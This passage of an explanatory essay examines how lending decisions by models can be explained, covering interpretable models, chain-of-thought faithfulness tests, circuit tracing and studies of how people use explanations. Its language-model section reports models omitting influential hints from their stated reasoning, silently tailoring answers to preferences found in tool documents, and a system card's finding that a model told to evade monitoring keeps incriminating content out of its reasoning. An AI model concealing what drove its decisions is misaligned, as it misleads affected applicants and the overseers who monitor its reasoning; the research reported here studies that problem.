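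Much of the recent evidence concerns the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which learns a separate curve for each input and adds up the results. Anyone can plot the curves to see what each input contributes. In *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025) compared the EBM with logistic regression, the lending industry's standard method, and with XGBoost, a black box that adds up many decision trees. They trained the models on Lending Club loans up to July 2015 and tested them on later ones. Their main measures included AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid.

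| Model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| EBM | 0.674 |
| XGBoost | 0.669 |
| Logistic regression | 0.665 |

An EBM using only the ten most important of the 87 inputs did about as well as the full XGBoost model. Schwartz and colleagues did not tune the original models extensively, so the EBM's small lead means little, but the results show no sign that interpretability reduced performance.

*Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a less favourable comparison, a 2015 benchmark of 41 methods on several credit datasets. In that benchmark, methods that combine many models consistently gained 3 to 5 points of AUROC (0.03 to 0.05). It predates the EBM, so it can't show how the best interpretable models would compare now. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (2024), Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues tested seven newer additive models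 against seven common alternatives on twenty datasets and found no strict trade-off.

*TabArena* (2025), a continuously updated benchmark, does show a gap. It ranks methods by Elo rating, the system used for chess players. With tuning and averaging over several versions of each model, the EBM scored 1292 and LightGBM, another black box made of trees, scored 1532. At that difference, LightGBM should beat the EBM on about four datasets in five, but the average difference in error was modest. The best method for each dataset had an error that was, on average, 14.4% lower than the EBM's and 8.3% lower than LightGBM's.

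Black boxes have also improved since then. *TabAbax* (2026) reports a later version of the leaderboard with 99 methods and 51 datasets. Kumo-Tabular, one of a new generation of networks pretrained for tabular data, won 94.6% of its comparisons. A lender that rejects such a model may now be giving up more accuracy than the comparisons with boosted trees suggest.

Averages also hide how much the accuracy lost by using an interpretable model varies from one problem to another. *XNNTab* (2025) reports that logistic regression came close to XGBoost on one dataset, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.701 against 0.716. On another dataset, logistic regression scored 0.358 against XGBoost's 0.974, but a decision tree reached 0.932, so much of the loss came from choosing the wrong interpretable model.

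The performance lost by using interpretable rules can also be concentrated in difficult cases. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) describes a system for decisions about donated kidneys that settles 93.5% of cases with interpretable rules. The system's average decision cost was 9.1% higher than XGBoost's. About two-thirds of the difference came from the 14.2% of kidneys that only one of its component models had certified.

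For lending, this evidence favours starting with an interpretable model and requiring a lender that prefers a black box to show, on its own data, how much accuracy it would lose by using the interpretable one. A real loss would matter, because with a less accurate model lenders refuse more people who would have repaid and lend to more people who can't. An interpretable alternative isn't available for every task. Leonelli (2026) observes in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* that nobody can replace a language model with a decision tree.

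### Equally accurate models with different reasons

Even full disclosure of a model doesn't explain why the lender chose it over others that predict equally well. Lender A's and lender B's formulas disagree only about people with exactly one problem. If a lender has ten such people among its 1,000 past borrowers, the accuracy of the two formulas can't differ by more than one percentage point. The lender could reasonably adopt either formula, although the two would refuse our applicant for different reasons. She would not learn from an accurate explanation of the chosen formula that the lender could have chosen the other.

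A milder version of this occurs in real models. The three Lending Club models had almost the same accuracy, but the most important input was the loan amount in the EBM and the credit score in XGBoost and logistic regression. The debt-to-income ratio came third in logistic regression, fourth in XGBoost and fifth in the EBM. Schwartz and colleagues consider the rankings largely consistent, and some of the differences may exist because they measured importance differently for each model. But a lender that lists only its top few reasons could give an applicant a different list depending on which model it had picked.

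Interpretable models do not remove the problem. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared seven interpretable methods on 79 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) scored slightly higher and one simple method did badly, but the scores of the others overlapped heavily, even though they included methods as different as decision trees, weighted sums and comparisons with similar past cases. This overlap also supports the case for interpretability, because when more models fit the data equally well, it is more likely that one of them is simple.

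A lender with several equally good models therefore has to justify its choice. It could prefer A's formula to B's because A's refuses fewer people and lets those it refuses qualify by fixing one problem. If it chooses B's, a person with high debt and a long history could fairly ask why, and might cite A's formula in an appeal. She would first have to know that the lender had an alternative, so the lender should keep a record of the models it rejected and how accurate they were.

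## Explaining the decisions of language models

Suppose a fourth lender gives our applicant's file to a language model, the kind of model behind chatbots. The model writes a paragraph about her high debt and short credit history, followed by the word "refuse". The paragraph is fluent enough to paste into a letter, but the lender still has to check it against what the model does, because a language model can write an equally fluent paragraph about debt when something else in the file led to the refusal.

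Researchers call the text in which a language model sets out its reasoning "stated reasoning" or "chain of thought". Developers train reasoning models to write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Each word the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so stated reasoning can help cause the decision, unlike a SHAP value. But it can also omit the factors that determined the decision.

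### Planting a hint in the question

To test whether a model's stated reasoning omits something that influenced its answer, researchers ask it a multiple-choice question twice. The second time, they add a hint that should not affect the answer. The hint points to a wrong option, for example by saying that a Stanford professor favours it. If the model switches to that option, the hint presumably made the difference, and the researchers check whether the stated reasoning mentions it.

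faithfulness rate = switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all switched answers

The fourth lender could run the same test by noting in the applicant's file that the branch manager has a bad feeling about her. If the decision changed from "approve" to "refuse" but the reasoning discussed only her debt, the reasoning would be unfaithful.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that they attributed suggested answers to authority figures, or arranged worked examples so that the right answers formed a pattern. The models' answers shifted, but their reasoning did not mention why. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. Young reports that when hints changed the models' answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Chen and colleagues also trained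 models in settings where following a hint earned a reward. The models learned to follow the hints but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. Young used two methods to judge whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint, and they gave quite different results for some models.

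| Model | Acknowledged, according to keywords and a panel | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6% | 89.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 66.5% | 56.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1% | 39.7% |

Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other method counted any telltale phrase, such as "the professor believes", as an acknowledgement and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models by this method but seventh by Claude Sonnet 4's judgments. DeepSeek-R1's faithfulness rate of 74.8% is also nearly twice the rate that Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests that the newer hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that the newer judge accepted more as an acknowledgement.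 A faithfulness rate is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the hints and the judge.

How often the model acknowledged a hint also depended on the kind of hint. According to Claude Sonnet 4, the model's reasoning acknowledged 79.4% of influential hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answers, but only 53.9% of those attributed to a professor and 35.5% of those presented as the model's own earlier answer. This is worrying for lending, because a loan file is more likely to contain a colleague's opinion or an earlier decision than answers obtained without authorisation.

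Applicants may see even less if they are shown only the final answer. In a rougher keyword count, the hints appeared in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young describes this as suppression, but the prompt asked the models only to select an option, so they had little reason to mention the hint in their answers. A lender that keeps only the answer may still be discarding the only mention of what changed it.

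### Influences that arrive through documents

Language models increasingly work as agents that fetch emails, notes and records. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether models disclose the influence of fetched material in their reasoning as reliably as they disclose the influence of a user's message. They wrote 5,000 cases in which a model could learn a user's preference, such as a political leaning, before giving advice on a topic such as a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The preference appeared in either the user's message or a document returned by a software tool, and was either stated outright or left for the model to infer from evidence such as a browsing history.

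The standard required the reasoning to record a decision to tailor the answer to the preference, which is stricter than requiring a mention of it. All 15 open-weight models, including some with over a trillion weights, met this standard less often when the preference came from a tool than when it came from the user, and less often when they had to infer it. The difference between user messages and tools ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B.

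Telling the models to attribute information to its source did not reliably help. It narrowed the gap in silent tailoring between tools and user messages on seven models and widened it on four. On four of those seven, the gap narrowed mostly because the models became less open about tailoring to preferences in the user's message.

Gema and colleagues then asked another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to spot tailored answers. Its AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.73, where 0.5 would be guessing. Reading the stated reasoning as well as the answer raised the AUROC by at most 0.019. A weaker monitor, GPT-4o-mini, gained slightly more from the reasoning, up to 0.027. The study did not establish that the preference caused each answer counted as tailored, so some may have matched it by coincidence. But the comparison between sources used identical wording, so coincidence is unlikely to explain why every model was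 less open about tools.

The newest commercial models give little reason to expect the problem to go away on its own. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model can control its stated reasoning better than its predecessor and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, and OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, add that the model can do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. They also reviewed disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and found that none reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests.

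### What these tests show about a single decision

Davies and Bearman distinguish three ways in which stated reasoning can be unfaithful, each of which needs its own test.

- The model may settle on an answer first and then write a justification for it. Hint tests can detect this.
- Writing the text may help the model to compute the answer even though the words don't describe the computation. Researchers look for this by cutting or altering the reasoning and checking whether the answer gets worse as they would expect.
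- The exact wording may carry hidden information. Researchers can reword the reasoning without changing its meaning and check whether performance drops.

A model that always acknowledged hints could still fail the other two tests. Its explanations could also omit an influence that nobody tested for. For example, if our applicant's postcode counted against her, a test that planted a remark from the branch manager would not reveal it.

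Randomness makes it even harder to draw conclusions about one person. Language models can give different answers to the same input, and *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) criticises existing faithfulness tests for overlooking this. Suppose that the fourth lender's model approves our applicant's file in 70% of runs and refuses it in 30%, and that the manager's remark has no effect. If a tester runs the file once without the remark and then once with it, there is a 21% chance (0.7 × 0.3) of an approval followed by a refusal. The tester would then wrongly conclude that the remark caused the refusal and that the model's reasoning was unfaithful because it omitted the remark.

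Running each version many times solves part of the problem. Suppose the tester finds that the remark raises the share of refusals from 30% to 80%. If the remark never turns a refusal into an approval, it causes five in every eight refusals of the file that contains it. But nobody can tell whether it caused the particular refusal our applicant received. A lender could reasonably decide each case by the majority result of many runs, which would at least give the applicant a stable decision to ask about.

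Asking a model to explain its decision can also change the decision. *From Plausible to Actionable* cites studies in which models performed worse when researchers asked them to explain themselves. A lender should therefore test the same prompt that it uses for real applications, including any request for reasons.

In another variant, *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted the hint into the model's own reasoning to test whether the model would disclose it. For example, one inserted instruction was to leave Einstein out of an answer, with either a mild excuse or a blatantly hostile one. The inserted reasoning changed the outputs, but the models did not admit that it had. An investigator therefore has reason to ask for the original reasoning as well as any explanation the model gives later.

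### Explanations that help predict the model

Instead of looking for omissions, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanation helps somebody predict what it will do in similar cases. They doubted that hint tests would remain useful, because more capable models should fall for fewer hints. But the open-weight models that Young tested still switched to the hinted answer in 20% to 45% of cases, depending on the model.

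Mayne and colleagues gave 18 models descriptions of people and asked, for example, whether a patient had heart disease or whether someone earned more than $50,000. Each model gave an answer and an explanation. Another model then had to predict the first model's answer about a similar person, who differed in at most two facts. It made one prediction without the explanation and one with it. The measure is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

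gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 80% of the time without explanations and 85% with them, the gain is 0.05 ÷ 0.20 = 25%.

Every model's explanations helped, with gains ranging from 11% to 37% over 7,000 pairs of cases. They also helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as a sign that models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack. The conclusions held when they used the models' stated reasoning instead of the explanations meant for users.

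The same experiment shows why a refused applicant should be cautious. Even the best explanations achieved little more than a third of the possible improvement. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

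This approach is closer to what our applicant needs than a hint test is. If the fourth lender's model explained that she was refused because she had both problems, she could predict that clearing her debt would be enough. The lender could test this prediction by running the altered file before sending the letter. The average gain across thousands of other people can't replace that check, because her explanation may be one of the misleading ones.

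### Looking inside the network

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study a network's internal parts without relying on what the model writes about itself. *Circuit Tracing*, which Anthropic published in 2025, describes one way to do this.

Researchers first need parts that a person can recognise. A single unit in a large network often responds to many unrelated things, so researchers train a second set of components, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce some of the network's internal calculations. The transcoder uses many features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognisable thing, such as Texas. Researchers then substitute the transcoder for the original components to make a replacement model.

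The researchers then calculate, for a given prompt, how strongly each active feature affects the others and the output. They draw the results as an attribution graph, with arrows running from the words of the prompt through the features to the answer. Finally, they suppress or strengthen features in the original network and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

A companion paper used this method to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed "Dallas" activating features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". It also showed a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead. This is better evidence than a plausible story about geography, because the researchers changed the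 supposed cause and got the predicted effect.

The method's coverage is much less impressive than the example. On ordinary text, the replacement model for the 18-layer network in *Circuit Tracing* predicted the same next word or word fragment as the original only about half the time. To make a graph match the original on a particular prompt, the researchers add correction terms that nobody has interpreted. They also take the network's attention as given, so a graph can show what information moved from one word to another but not why attention moved it there. In the companion paper, they reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

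Rudin's complaint that post-hoc explanations are second models that imitate the first therefore also applies to part of this method. The experiments on the original network address this complaint, but explaining a decision about a four-page loan file would require many more experiments than explaining the answer to a question about Dallas. An unexplained correction term could also hide the factor the applicant wanted to challenge.

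### What makes an internal explanation valid

*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) draws on the philosophy of science to set out criteria for judging such accounts. It begins with four conditions that every mechanistic explanation must meet.

A satisfactory explanation must be about the model itself rather than the software around it, refer to real entities inside the model, trace a continuous chain of causes, and make predictions that a test could prove wrong. The account of Dallas and Austin plausibly meets these conditions, at least for the parts that the researchers checked by intervening. SHAP values do not, because they describe how inputs relate to outputs without identifying anything in between.

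The first condition creates a problem for the fourth lender because many systems choose each word at random, according to the probabilities that the network supplies. A mechanistic explanation might fully account for a 60% probability of "refuse", but our applicant's refusal also depended on the random choice that followed, which happens outside the network.

Several explanations may be valid, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi add a longer list of virtues for choosing between them, and they consider three of these the most important.

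An explanation can be simple in the sense that it assumes few entities, has a short description, or is the output of a short program. These measures can rank explanations differently, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi say the field has not yet settled on one.

An explanation is **hard to vary** if nobody can improve it by making small changes. They express this as a local maximum of

log P(data | E) − k(E)

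where P(data | E) is the probability that explanation E gives to the observed data and k(E) is its complexity. Someone might explain lender B's decisions by claiming that it refuses people with high debt, and then add an exception for each person it refused with low debt. Every exception improves the first term, but it also increases the complexity. Replacing the whole list with "or a short history" would give a better score, so the version with the exceptions is not hard to vary.

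**Fruitfulness** is an explanation's success with data that were not available when it was devised. The rule "high debt or a short history" is fruitful if it correctly predicts lender B's decision about the next applicant.

These virtues are reasonable guides, but a network may not work in a simple way. Training may have produced a patchwork of special rules for different applicants, in which case the true explanation would be long. An investigator who favours a simple account should check that it isn't simple just because it ignores people like the applicant.

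### How three methods measure up

Sparse autoencoders, one of the main tools for finding features, represent a network's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that sparse autoencoders make testable predictions and fit data beyond the examples used to build them, but they doubt that the explanations are hard to vary. Some features help to reconstruct the activity but have little effect on the network's output, and researchers can keep enlarging the dictionary without much justification. A version that minimises the total length of the description limits this growth, but researchers do not yet know how to pick out only the features that matter to the network's behaviour.

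Circuit analysis looks for the part of a network that carries out a particular task. It does well on tracing causes and on testability. Researchers also want a circuit to be complete, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi state as a requirement that

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

be small for every set K of parts in the circuit. C is the circuit, M is the whole model and F measures what each of them does.

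Suppose Lender B's model is a network with one part that responds to high debt and another that responds to a short history, and either part alone can raise the score to 0.9. A proposed circuit containing only the debt part gives our applicant 0.9, the same as the whole network, and so appears to explain her refusal. If we switch off the debt part in both, the circuit's score falls to 0.1, but the network's stays at 0.9 because the other part still works. The difference of 0.8 shows that the circuit is incomplete. A lender that relied on it would wrongly tell her to pay off her debt.

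Researchers also want a circuit to have no unnecessary parts, but removing parts can make it less complete or a worse match for the network's behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi find that circuit analysis is weakest at connecting its results to each other. Researchers usually explain one task at a time, without general laws about which circuits to expect in a network or how those circuits relate.

Compact proofs rank highest in their assessment. This method takes an explanation found by other means and evaluates it by turning it into a program that proves a minimum level of accuracy for the network. Running a small network on every possible input proves its exact accuracy, but requires no understanding of how the network works. A good explanation lets the program prove almost as high a figure with much less computation. The method therefore favors explanations that are both accurate and simple.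 Its main drawback is that nobody yet knows how to obtain informative guarantees for much larger models.

These ratings are two researchers' judgements of how far each method takes the virtues into account. They are useful for seeing what a method neglects, but they don't measure how often its explanations are right.

### Two accounts of the same network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi were responding partly to a case in which two explanations both seemed valid but described incompatible mechanisms. Chughtai and colleagues in 2023 and Stander and colleagues in 2024 studied small networks trained on the same mathematical task, which resembles working out the combined effect of two shuffles of a few cards. In the first account, the network represents each shuffle as a table of numbers and multiplies the tables. In the second, it sorts the shuffles into families and keeps track of which families the answer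 could belong to.

Wu and colleagues, who pointed out the conflict in 2024, proposed a more complete account as a step towards reconciling the two earlier ones. They turned it into a compact proof that guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks they trained on one version of the task. The earlier accounts alone yielded no useful guarantee. Further work can sometimes show that one explanation is better, and this case also shows that an explanation can look convincing to experts and still miss something important.

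Other work suggests that conflicting explanations are common. Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough for them to list every candidate explanation. They found that several different circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, that a single circuit could have several interpretations, and that several algorithms could match the network's internal states. The usual tests did not single out one explanation. Nobody can make such a list for a large language model, so a researcher who finds one good explanation can't assume it is the only one.

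How much this matters depends on the purpose of the explanation. Lender B's formula uses max(D, H), the larger of the two problems, but a program that computed D + H − D·H instead would give the same score to all four kinds of applicant, by different steps. Our applicant has no reason to care which one the lender uses. A developer would care if the lender began to record problems by degree, because the two versions could then lead to different decisions. With D = 0.4 and H = 0.4, the first gives a refusal score of 0.42, an approval, and the second gives 0.612, a refusal.

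### Usefulness as the test

Some researchers prefer to judge internal explanations by what people can do with them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, citing Marks, count success on practical tasks as an important kind of fruitfulness. Researchers have tested features from sparse autoencoders by using them to remove knowledge from a model or to build classifiers that don't rely on misleading cues. An explanation that merely sounds right is unlikely to pass such a test. Testing for usefulness also avoids the dispute over uniqueness, since two incompatible explanations can both be useful.

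This seems the better test for a developer. If suppressing a feature that responds to foreign surnames stops the fourth lender's model from treating otherwise identical applicants differently, the developer has fixed the fault, whichever account of the mechanism is right. The test is less suitable for a dispute about a past decision. The repair might work because suppressing the feature disrupts something else, and it would not prove that a surname was the reason for a particular refusal. Showing that would require rerunning the applicant's original file with the feature suppressed and everything else unchanged, enough times to rule out chance.

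### Language models built to be interpretable

Developers can try to build a language model with readable parts instead of explaining a finished one. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes work of this kind at the company Guide Labs. The paper criticizes existing methods because developers train a model without regard to explanation and then hope that some tool will find one. For instance, a tool may find a feature that reconstructs the network's activity but that the network doesn't use.

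Their model, Steerling-8B, has about eight billion weights. To train it, they first built a system that labelled over a trillion words and word fragments of text with more than 33,000 concepts. They then added a layer just before the model's output that represents these concepts. The score for each possible next word is a sum, so anyone with access to the model can split it exactly:

score = contributions of named concepts + contribution of everything else

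For any passage it writes, the model offers three attributions.

- **Input.** The first identifies which parts of the prompt affected the output. SHAP has to fill in missing inputs with values from elsewhere, but this model learned during training to handle blanked-out words, so removing a word does not present it with something it has never seen.
- **Concepts.** The second gives each concept's contribution to the output. Developers can also strengthen or suppress a concept and see what changes, without retraining the model.
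- **Training data.** The third retrieves passages from the training data that are related to the output, which may help a developer find out where a fault came from.

Suppose that such a model's score for "refuse" is 3.0, with 1.4 from debt, 0.9 from short credit history, 0.2 from place of birth and 0.5 from everything else. Its score for "approve" is 2.9, with nothing from place of birth. Suppressing place of birth would lower the score for "refuse" to 2.8 and reverse the decision. A list of the two largest contributions would omit place of birth, even though its effect on the decision gives the applicant grounds to complain. The lender should therefore report each concept's contribution and also test what happens when that concept is suppressed.

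Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar open models, which had used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. They also trained smaller models with and without the concept layer, over a thousandfold range of computing power. The layer reduced performance only slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale, while their measures of interpretability improved. The layer makes up 4% of the weights in Steerling-8B, and they calculate that it would make up less than 1% of the weights in the largest models.

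These results weaken the assumption that a language model has to be opaque to perform well. They don't show whether the most capable models, which are far larger than this one, have to be opaque. The claim about costs at that scale is a projection. Madsen and colleagues also chose the measures of interpretability themselves.

The more serious limit for explaining decisions is that the exact sum covers only the last step, from concepts to words. An ordinary neural network does everything before that, so the sum can show that "high debt" contributed 1.4 to a refusal but not how the network classed the applicant's debt as high. If the network counted a repaid loan as outstanding, the concept attribution would be arithmetically correct and the refusal would still be wrong. The input attribution might point to the line about the loan, but someone would have to read the file to find the error.

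## Testing whether people understand the explanation

Suppose lender A sends our applicant its EU notice, which states the lender's whole rule. She reads it quickly, sees two problems listed, and decides to fix both before she reapplies. The notice is true and is consistent with only one pattern of decisions, yet she may spend years building a credit history she doesn't need. An explanation can also fail someone who understands every word, if it makes her trust a decision she should have questioned.

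To find these failures, researchers have to give the explanation to readers and see what those readers do, because comparing the explanation with the model won't reveal them. This means defining understanding, which Páez sets as the field's aim, in terms of something researchers can observe.

### What researchers measure

The most direct way to test whether people understand an explanation is to ask them to predict the model's output. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) describes an experiment in which people worked out a model's output for one input and then for a changed version of it. The second task is closer to what our applicant needs, since she wants to know what will happen once she clears her debt.

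Researchers also test whether people notice the model's mistakes and whether they rely on it only when it is right. A test of reliance needs cases where the model is right and cases where it is wrong, because someone who accepts every recommendation would score perfectly if the model were always right.

Asking people whether an explanation was clear, helpful or trustworthy is much easier than testing whether they understood it, but a satisfied reader may still be unable to use the explanation. In several of the experiments below, satisfaction or confidence rose without any improvement in judgement. A lender still has some reason to care about the answers, because people may not finish reading a notice they dislike.

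### A simple model and an apartment with three bathrooms

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments on whether people work better with a model they can read. In total, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model used either two facts about each apartment or eight. Some people saw its formula, which in the two-fact version added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, and others saw only its output. Everyone saw the same apartments and, with one exception, the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

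For each apartment, let m be the model's prediction, g the person's guess at that prediction, and u the person's own final estimate of the price. Then

simulation error = |m − g|

deviation = |m − u|

A low simulation error means that the person can predict the model's output, and a low deviation means that she follows it. Following the model is good for ordinary apartments but bad for those it gets badly wrong.

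In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-fact formula were best at predicting the model's prices. But they followed the model no more closely than people who saw the eight-fact model as a black box. On ordinary apartments, everybody would have done better by copying the model. The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model's price was far too high. People who could see a formula corrected this price less than people who couldn't.

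The second experiment repeated these results with prices closer to the American average. In the third, people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the formula no longer did any harm. The fourth warned some participants about unusual apartments. The formula still made people without the warning worse at correcting the model, but it made no significant difference for those who got the warning. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the numbers in the formula distracted people from the unusual apartment in front of them. If so, a loan officer should form a view of the applicant's file before looking at the model's score or the reasons for it.

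### Explanations that persuade people of wrong answers

Many earlier studies had found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in those studies the AI was much better at the task than the people, so anything that made people follow its advice more often would have raised their scores. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time.

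Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 people and chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. One task was to say whether the writer of a beer review liked the beer. People alone scored 82% and the AI scored 84%. The score was 89% for people who saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and 88% for those who also saw LIME highlights of the words behind the answer. The difference was not significant.

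That average combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and on logic questions from a law school entrance test, explaining the AI's chosen answer helped people when that answer was right and hurt them when it was wrong. On book reviews, the explanations helped even when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most of its mistakes there were obvious. A person wrote the explanations for the logic questions, including arguments for the AI's wrong answers. Better writing might not solve the problem, then, because a good argument for a wrong answer is still persuasive.

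Language models produce such arguments easily. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a study in which people thought aloud while using a model's answers, followed by a larger controlled experiment. Explanations made people rely more on the answers, including incorrect ones. When people noticed inconsistencies in an explanation, they relied less on incorrect answers. Links to sources made people rely more on correct answers and less on incorrect ones. A link lets the reader check the answer against something other than the model's own prose, and a lender could do the same by citing the relevant entry in the applicant's credit file.

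### Clinicians and a biased model

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American clinicians descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. Without help, the clinicians' diagnoses were right 73.0% of the time. Help from an ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 if the model also provided heatmaps of the parts of the X-ray it had relied on.

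The researchers also built biased models. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, reports that one of them gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points without heatmaps and 9.1 points with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial can't rule out a benefit from the heatmaps of up to 7.2 points, but even that would have left the clinicians less accurate than with no AI.

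The heatmaps had exposed the bias by highlighting irrelevant features such as low bone density. A developer might have recognised these as signs of age and become suspicious. The clinicians had the same evidence but mostly did not benefit from it, so an explanation can be true and reveal the fault that matters without helping its reader.

A smaller study suggests that heatmaps may add little even when the model is sound. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans improved from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI's predictions. With explanations as well, they reached 88.5%, but the further gain was not significant.

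### Refused borrowers who feel more confident

The experiment closest to our applicant's position comes from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates lenders. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, asked 8,860 British adults to imagine themselves as each of five loan applicants and to accept or challenge each decision. Two decisions were correct. The other three were wrongful refusals, one caused by a false entry about debt collection, one by a model that looked at a single factor, and one by a model that ignored an income of £280,000.

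Each person saw one of four explanations. The simplest listed all the data available to the model, with averages for past applicants. The second showed only the factors the model used and their importance. The third added averages and sources to these, and the fourth also included the exact decision rule. The table gives the results for the simplest explanation and the change from them, in percentage points, for each of the others.

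| | All available data | Factors used | Combination | Combination and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged correctly, all five decisions | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Challenged the false entry | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Challenged the reliance on one factor | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Challenged the ignored income | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Named the most important factor | 67% | +18 | +16 | +18 |
| Felt confident about challenging errors | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

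People who saw the fuller explanations were better at naming the most important factor and felt more confident, but on average they were worse at judging the decisions. They were also no better at identifying the algorithm's role in a decision. Only 46% of people with the simplest explanation got that right, and two of the other three groups did significantly worse. Belton and colleagues suggest that people who saw how the model decided checked whether it had followed its logic and stopped asking whether the logic was any good. They offer this as a hypothesis, since they did not design the experiment to test it. People could also check the false entry against the applicant's profile, whereas the other two errors required them to judge that somebody with a high income would probably repay.

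Lender A should still tell our applicant its rule, because she can't plan without it. But a notice that states the rule clearly may make her less likely to object to it, and a lender that tested only whether she could apply the rule would not detect this effect.

### How rarely researchers test explanations on people

In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how often researchers run such tests. They searched the titles and abstracts in Scopus, a large research database, for terms such as "explainable AI" and found 18,254 papers. Only 253 of these also used a phrase such as "human evaluation", "user feedback" or "end-user test".

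Three people scored each of these papers. A paper passed if it reported any experiment in which people evaluated the proposed method. A comparison with labels that people had supplied earlier didn't count, and neither did a claim that the method was explainable by design. Sixteen papers were off topic, 109 failed and 128 passed. The 128 that passed are 0.7% of the full set of 18,254.

This figure is almost certainly too low. Suh and colleagues read only the 253 papers and treated the other 18,001 as untested. Their list of search phrases left out "user study", a common term for such experiments. The abstract of *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* mentions "user studies" but none of the listed phrases, so the search would have missed an experiment with 1,626 people. Suh and colleagues point out that even a tenfold undercount would raise the share only to 7%. They also cite an earlier review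 of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which about one in five had tested with users. The true share is uncertain, but by any of these figures most papers offer no evidence that people understand the explanations.

The tests were also easy to pass. Thirteen of the 128 papers didn't report how many people took part, and many only asked participants whether the method was explainable, or which of two explanations was more explainable when one was obviously bad.

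### Fit to the model and fit to the world

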